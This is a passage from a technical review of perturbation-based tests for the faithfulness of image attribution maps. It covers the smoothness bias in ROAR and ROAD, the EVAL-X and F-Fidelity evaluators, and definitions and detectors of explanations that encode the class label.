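If the tests used the original network throughout, the results apply to ROAD as defined, but part of the drop in accuracy could come from unfamiliar images. An image with a large blurred patch looks less like a photograph than one with scattered pixels filled to match their surroundings. Either way, the linear fill did not remove the advantage of smooth maps.

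### Whether smoother maps are better explanations

Smooth maps might deserve their higher scores. A convolutional network responds to patterns spanning many pixels, so a map that marks a whole eye may describe the network better than one that marks a few dots within it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, says that SmoothGrad's averaging reduces noise and artefacts.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used smoothing to check whether their masks succeeded by exploiting quirks of the network. Their method learns which region to delete in order to lower a class score. They blurred the learned masks, turned them into binary shapes and applied these to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class scores still fell quickly, whether they edited the region with a constant colour, noise or a blur. This makes it less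 likely that the masks relied on fine artefacts. Showing that the masks marked the right regions would also call for measuring how far the scores fall when solid shapes of the same size cover other parts of the image.

Some researchers now infer faithfulness directly from such scores. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM, whose maps cover the whole hand and some of its surroundings, with Grad-CAM++, a variant whose maps stay close to the fingers. When the test kept only the marked region, confidence dropped by an average of 54% with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++. The paper concludes that the broader maps describe the network more accurately. But a broader region keeps more of the photograph, so confidence would probably drop less even if the extra area were chosen arbitrarily.

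The paper's deletion test is fairer because it removes pixels in order and compares the methods over the whole range. In that test, the area under the confidence curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.110 for Grad-CAM++, where lower is better. Both methods start from coarse feature maps, so it is unclear how much a difference in smoothness contributed to the gap.

In a test on breast scans, a diffuse map was not enough for a good deletion score. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven kinds of map on a vision transformer. They blocked the transformer's attention to the removed patches, so they needed no fill. Grad-CAM looked more diffuse than the other methods on a scan with a malignant lesion, and it tied for the best deletion score, with an area of 0.336 compared with 0.512 for random removal. A version of Grad-CAM that averages its maps over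 all classes was also diffuse, but its area was 0.475, the worst of all the methods that don't target a class. However, the test removed whole patches for every method, which rules out the fine scattering that matters most in ROAR.

None of this shows that blurring makes a map more faithful. The max-pooling results and the random rectangle are both evidence against greater faithfulness as a general explanation for the advantage of smooth masks. The rectangle lowers accuracy even though it contains no information about any network.

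### Reporting smoothness alongside the score

Song and colleagues do not advise against using ROAR or ROAD, but they recommend never declaring one attribution method superior based on these scores alone. They also recommend reporting total variation next to accuracy so that readers can see how much of a ranking follows smoothness. They expect similar problems in other perturbation tests, although they tested only these two, and they warn that the bias may take a different form in non-image data.

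Reporting total variation does not show how to correct for it. Subtracting the part of the score that smoothness predicts would unfairly lower the score of a method whose maps are smooth because the network relies on solid regions. A more direct check is to blur all the methods' maps equally and rank them again. If two methods swap places, smoothness probably affected their original order.

Besides the usual random pixels, evaluators can use random rectangles, or random blobs as smooth as the real masks, as baselines. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) uses similar synthetic maps, made without reference to any model, to check evaluation methods. Such maps should score worse than real ones, and a test that ranks them higher is unreliable.

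Another option is to add a measure that removes no pixels. Besides its ROAD results, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports how well the highest-scoring areas overlap with objects and their bounding boxes. Solid holes cannot distort these overlap measures. But a map can score well on them by marking the object even when the network relied on the background, and a smooth map may fill a bounding box better than a scattered one.

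## Evaluators trained on masks unrelated to the class

Noisy linear imputation is meant to hide the mask from the network. An evaluator can instead leave the mask visible and train the network on images with randomly chosen pixels removed. Any given mask shape is then as likely to appear on a photograph of a dog as on one of a truck, so the network does not learn to link the shape with a class.

Two tests work this way. EVAL-X trains a new network on random masks, and F-Fidelity fine-tunes the original one.

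### Explainers that pass on the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues built EVAL-X to expose a fault in explainers that learn which pixels to select, such as L2X and INVASE. Each of these has a selector network, which takes the whole image and selects some pixels, and a predictor network, which predicts the class from only those pixels. The two networks are trained together to make the prediction correct, so the selector can classify the image itself and encode the class for the predictor in its choice of pixels.

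A selector can encode the class in its choice of a single pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so that choice can carry up to $\log_2 784\approx 9.6$ bits, while identifying the digit takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues prove that an optimal selector picks at most one pixel if the image determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and training penalizes every extra pixel. When they limited L2X to one pixel per image, its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly.

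Retraining would not expose an explainer that encodes the class in its choice of pixels, because a new network could learn the same code. The paper raises this objection to ROAR. Its own test keeps the selected pixels, as LeRF (least relevant first) does, so a code the evaluator can read would raise the explainer's score.

### How EVAL-X works

1. For each training image, flip a fair coin for every pixel. Keep the pixel on heads and replace it with a reserved mask value on tails.
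2. Train a network to predict the label from the result, with new coin flips each time.
3. On test images, keep only the pixels that the explainer selected, and measure how well this network predicts the label.

With $r$ for the coin flips and $m(x,r)$ for the masked image, training looks for the network $q$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{x,C}\;\mathbb E_{r}\big[\log q(C\mid m(x,r))\big]$$

This average is highest when $q$ gives the true probability of each class. The network sees the surviving values $x_R$ and also their positions, but the coin flips do not depend on the image or its class, so the positions add nothing:

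$$P(C\mid x_R,r)=P(C\mid x_R)$$

A network retrained under ROAR learns $P(C\mid x_R,M)$ instead of $P(C\mid x_R)$, where the mask $M$ is computed from the image. Wherever the two differ, the choice of which pixels to remove reveals information about the class that the remaining pixel values do not.

Suppose that, for the images with a white disc on the left or the right, an explainer keeps only one background pixel, in the top left corner if the disc is on the left and in the top right corner otherwise. A retrained network can reach 100% accuracy by predicting the class from the pixel's position. In EVAL-X's training data, a mask that leaves only the top left corner visible is equally likely for both classes, and the corner is grey in both. The ideal EVAL-X network therefore gives each side a probability of one half, and its accuracy is 50%.

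The leak also disappears with EVAL-X under MoRF when every mask covers both possible places for the disc and the mask's leftover pixels reveal which side the disc is on in 90% of the images. Retraining with a black fill gives 90% accuracy, while EVAL-X gives 50%.

However, if the mask covers only the disc's half, EVAL-X still reaches 100%. The other half is visibly empty, and during training a visibly empty right half always meant a disc on the left. The surviving pixels reveal the class, not the mask's outline, but a perfect mask still gets the worst possible MoRF score. With a grey fill and retraining, it would get the best. EVAL-X is better suited to tests that keep the selected pixels, since the disc then stays visible.

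### What EVAL-X found

Jethani and colleagues compared L2X and INVASE with REAL-X, their own explainer, whose predictor learns from random masks as EVAL-X does. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains selector and predictor together. These are the accuracies on MNIST, where a network that saw whole images reached 97.8%:

| Explainer | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
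| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where the two classes were about equally common, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%.

REAL-X leads partly because its selector trains against the same kind of network that later scores it. In a more independent check, two radiologists ranked the four explanations for each of 50 X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29.

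The researchers used artificial data with eleven features to test whether one network can replace a separate network for each mask. They trained a network for each of the 2,048 subsets of features and scored the explainers again with these networks. The score was the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of two classes. EVAL-X's scores were at most 0.027 lower than those from the separate networks, and REAL-X came first on all three datasets with both methods of scoring. The paper says that the order of the explainers was preserved, but L2X and INVASE swapped the last two places on one dataset.

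### Random masks rarely look like attribution masks

With eleven features, training can cover every possible mask, which is impossible with images. For a CIFAR-10 image, the coin flips keep 512 of the 1,024 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 16. Nearly every training mask therefore keeps between 45% and 55% of the pixels, whereas ROAR removes anywhere from 10% to 90% of them. The coin flips also scatter the removed pixels, and the chance that they remove every pixel of a given ten-by-ten block is $2^{-100}$.

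EVAL-X can therefore bring back the problem that retraining was meant to solve. An attribution mask that removes a whole object may confuse the network because it has never seen such a hole. L2X's 11.4% on MNIST may be partly due to this, since the network had almost never seen an image with one visible pixel. However, accuracy should be low anyway because a single background pixel gives so little information about the digit.

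An evaluator can train on any masks whose choice does not depend on the image or its class, not only those drawn by fair coin flips. The masks could be random blocks, for example, or vary in the share removed. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) draws the training masks at random from the selections that explainers can make. For attribution methods, this would mean training on real masks shuffled among the images and testing with each mask on its own image. The network would have trained on the masks' shapes but could not have learned to connect them with classes.

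Errors on unfamiliar masks can add noise, but they can also raise the score of an explainer that leaks the class. In an example by Puli and colleagues, two of four inputs determine the label and the other two, $n_1$ and $n_2$, are pure noise. Suppose the network wrongly predicts 1 whenever it is given only $n_1$, and 0 whenever it is given only $n_2$. An explainer that keeps only $n_1$ when the label is 1 and only $n_2$ when it is 0 then gets a perfect score, even though the network never learned that the choice of input encodes the label.

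### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues reduce the mismatch by changing the removal step as well. They fine-tune the original network on images from which they randomly remove up to a share $\beta$ of the input. At test time, they remove only a random sample of the pixels that the attribution method marked, and never more than the network met in fine-tuning. If an image has $d$ pixels and the method marks $s$ of them, the share of marked pixels removed is

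$$\alpha=\min\Big(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\;\frac{\beta d}{s}\Big)$$

where the evaluator chooses $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$. Suppose a method marks 512 of 1,024 pixels, $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without the cap, the test would remove 256 pixels. The cap lowers $\alpha$ to 0.2, so the test removes about 102. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over the random samples.

This controls how many pixels are removed but not where. Removing a hundred pixels from one object still leaves a different pattern than removing a hundred from across the whole image.

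Sampling should also shrink the advantage of smooth maps, because a solid marked area no longer becomes a solid hole. The test also removes less evidence, because most of a missing pixel's neighbours remain.

To compare tests, Zheng and colleagues made explanations whose order of quality they knew. They added noise to maps from SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM in six steps from none to 100%, so that each version should be worse than the one before. They then ranked the versions by the area under each test's curve, with 5% to 95% of the pixels marked. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the true order when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels. As before, 1 means identical orders. The paper prints the opposite signs for this removal order.

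| Data and maps | Original network, full removal | ROAR | Original network, random removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost exactly backwards. A leak could cause this, because a clean map has a readable outline that noise breaks up. But the original network, which had never trained on masks, also nearly reversed the order, so the leak may not be the whole explanation.

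R-Fidelity, which removes pixels at random without fine-tuning, matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing fewer pixels at random. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100.

All four tests recovered the order perfectly on both image datasets when they kept the highest-ranked pixels. On boiler sensor readings, the tests differed more when they kept the highest-ranked inputs, with correlations of 0.36 for ROAR and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

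Noise makes a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a test that merely scored smoother maps higher would still recover the known order. Ordering six versions of one map is also easier than ranking different attribution methods, which may differ in subtler ways.

The cap also lets F-Fidelity estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose 100 pixels are decisive and a method ranks them first. If it marks 300, a fixed number of random removals from those 300 will mostly hit irrelevant pixels, and the score drops. Zheng and colleagues prove that with a low enough cap, the score peaks when the number of marked pixels equals the number of decisive ones. The proof assumes that pixels fall into tiers, with equal importance within each tier, and that the method ranks them by their Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over all combinations of the other pixels.

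### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give a general definition of the fault that EVAL-X was built to catch. Let $v$ be a set of inputs and $x_v$ their values, and let $E_v=1$ if the explanation selects exactly that set. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

$$P(C\mid x_v,\,E_v=1)\ne P(C\mid x_v)$$

In words, knowing that the explanation chose these inputs says more about the class than their values do.

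Their main example has three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ in 90% of cases. If $c=0$, it equals $b$ in 90% of cases. The explanation shows only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$. A person who knows only that $a=1$ should give label 1 a probability of 70%. The selection of $a$ reveals that $c=1$, which raises the probability to 90%, so the explanation is encoding.

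This definition also avoids an error in the one by Rong and colleagues, which wrongly counts a mask that removes a single pixel of the disc as leaking the class. The visible part of the disc already determines the class, so the choice of which pixel to remove adds no information about the class, and the surviving pixels do not encode that choice.

### Which tests detect encoding

Puli and colleagues call a test a weak detector if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one.

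ROAR is not even a weak detector. In the three-input example, removing $a$ when $c=1$ leaves $b$ and $c$, which together contain no information about the label. A retrained network can only guess, so the explanation gets ROAR's best score even though it hides $c$. The mask's outline reveals $c$, but this does not cause the failure, because $c$ alone contains no information about the label.

EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Its score here is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so values closer to zero are better:

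| Inputs shown | Encoding | EVAL-X score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, with $a$ or $b$ as $c$ dictates | No | −0.33 | 90% |
| $a$ or $b$ as $c$ dictates, $c$ hidden | Yes | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | 50% |

The encoding explanation scores below the best one but above two that hide nothing. Even weak detection depends on using probabilities, as the accuracy column shows. When $c$ is hidden, the network assigns only 70% probability to an answer that is right 90% of the time. This underconfidence lowers the logarithmic score but not the accuracy. Evaluators who report only EVAL-X's accuracy therefore lose the guarantee.

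Puli and colleagues repeated the comparison with images made of four patches. A colour patch determined whether the animal at the top right or the one at the bottom right, a cat or a dog, set the label. For ROAR, the score is the retrained network's loss, and higher is better in every column:

| Patches shown | Encoding | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the deciding animal | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
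| Always the bottom right animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position spells out the prediction | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best suggests the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Deciding animal, colour hidden | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The third row is the closest to an outline that reveals the class. EVAL-X gave it −0.69, the score for a coin flip between two classes, so EVAL-X gives no credit to codes based on position alone. ROAR also gave it the lowest score, as expected if the removed patch's position helped the retrained network. EVAL-X can still reward an explanation whose visible values point to the right answer for a hidden reason.

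REAL-X had this problem. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one patch per image, it selected the animal that determined the label and hid the colour in every image.

Such scores are easy to raise deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that take only the predicted label from the model and pick words by how strongly they are associated with it. With ten words per review, EVAL-X's network reached 83.7% accuracy, above the paper's cutoff for detecting encoding.

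Puli and colleagues propose a test called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight times the information that the choice of inputs adds about the label once their values are known. They prove that for any pair of an encoding explanation and a non-encoding one, STRIPE-X ranks the two correctly if the weight is large enough. Weaker encoding requires a larger weight, so no fixed weight is guaranteed to work for every pair. They used a weight of 20 throughout, which separated the explanations in the table.

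Estimating the penalty requires a model that predicts which set of inputs an explanation will select. This is feasible with four patches, but gradient-based methods may produce a different mask for almost every photograph. It is therefore hard to measure how strongly methods such as Integrated Gradients encode in this sense on ordinary images.

### Cost and comparison with ROAD

ROAR trains 56 networks to test eight attribution methods at seven removal shares in one removal order. EVAL-X trains one network and F-Fidelity fine-tunes one, and either network can then score every method at every share. All three alternatives to ROAR need attribution maps only for the test images, because ROAD trains no networks and the training masks in EVAL-X and F-Fidelity do not come from an attribution method.

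Like ROAR, EVAL-X tests a separate network trained on the true labels, rather than the network that the method explains. Puli and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with the original model's predictions when the aim is to explain the model rather than the data. F-Fidelity starts from the original network's weights, but fine-tuning can still change which pixels the network relies on.

No published study appears to rank the same attribution methods by ROAD and by either EVAL-X or F-Fidelity. In their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues compare F-Fidelity with ROAR and with tests on the original network, but not with ROAD. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* argues that EVAL-X and ROAD, like ROAR, ignore the size of the attribution scores. A direct comparison would be useful because the two approaches have different weaknesses. ROAD hides the mask and keeps the original network, while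 EVAL-X shows the mask and replaces the network. If their rankings agreed, a shared error would be a less plausible explanation than it is for ROAD's agreement with debiased retraining.
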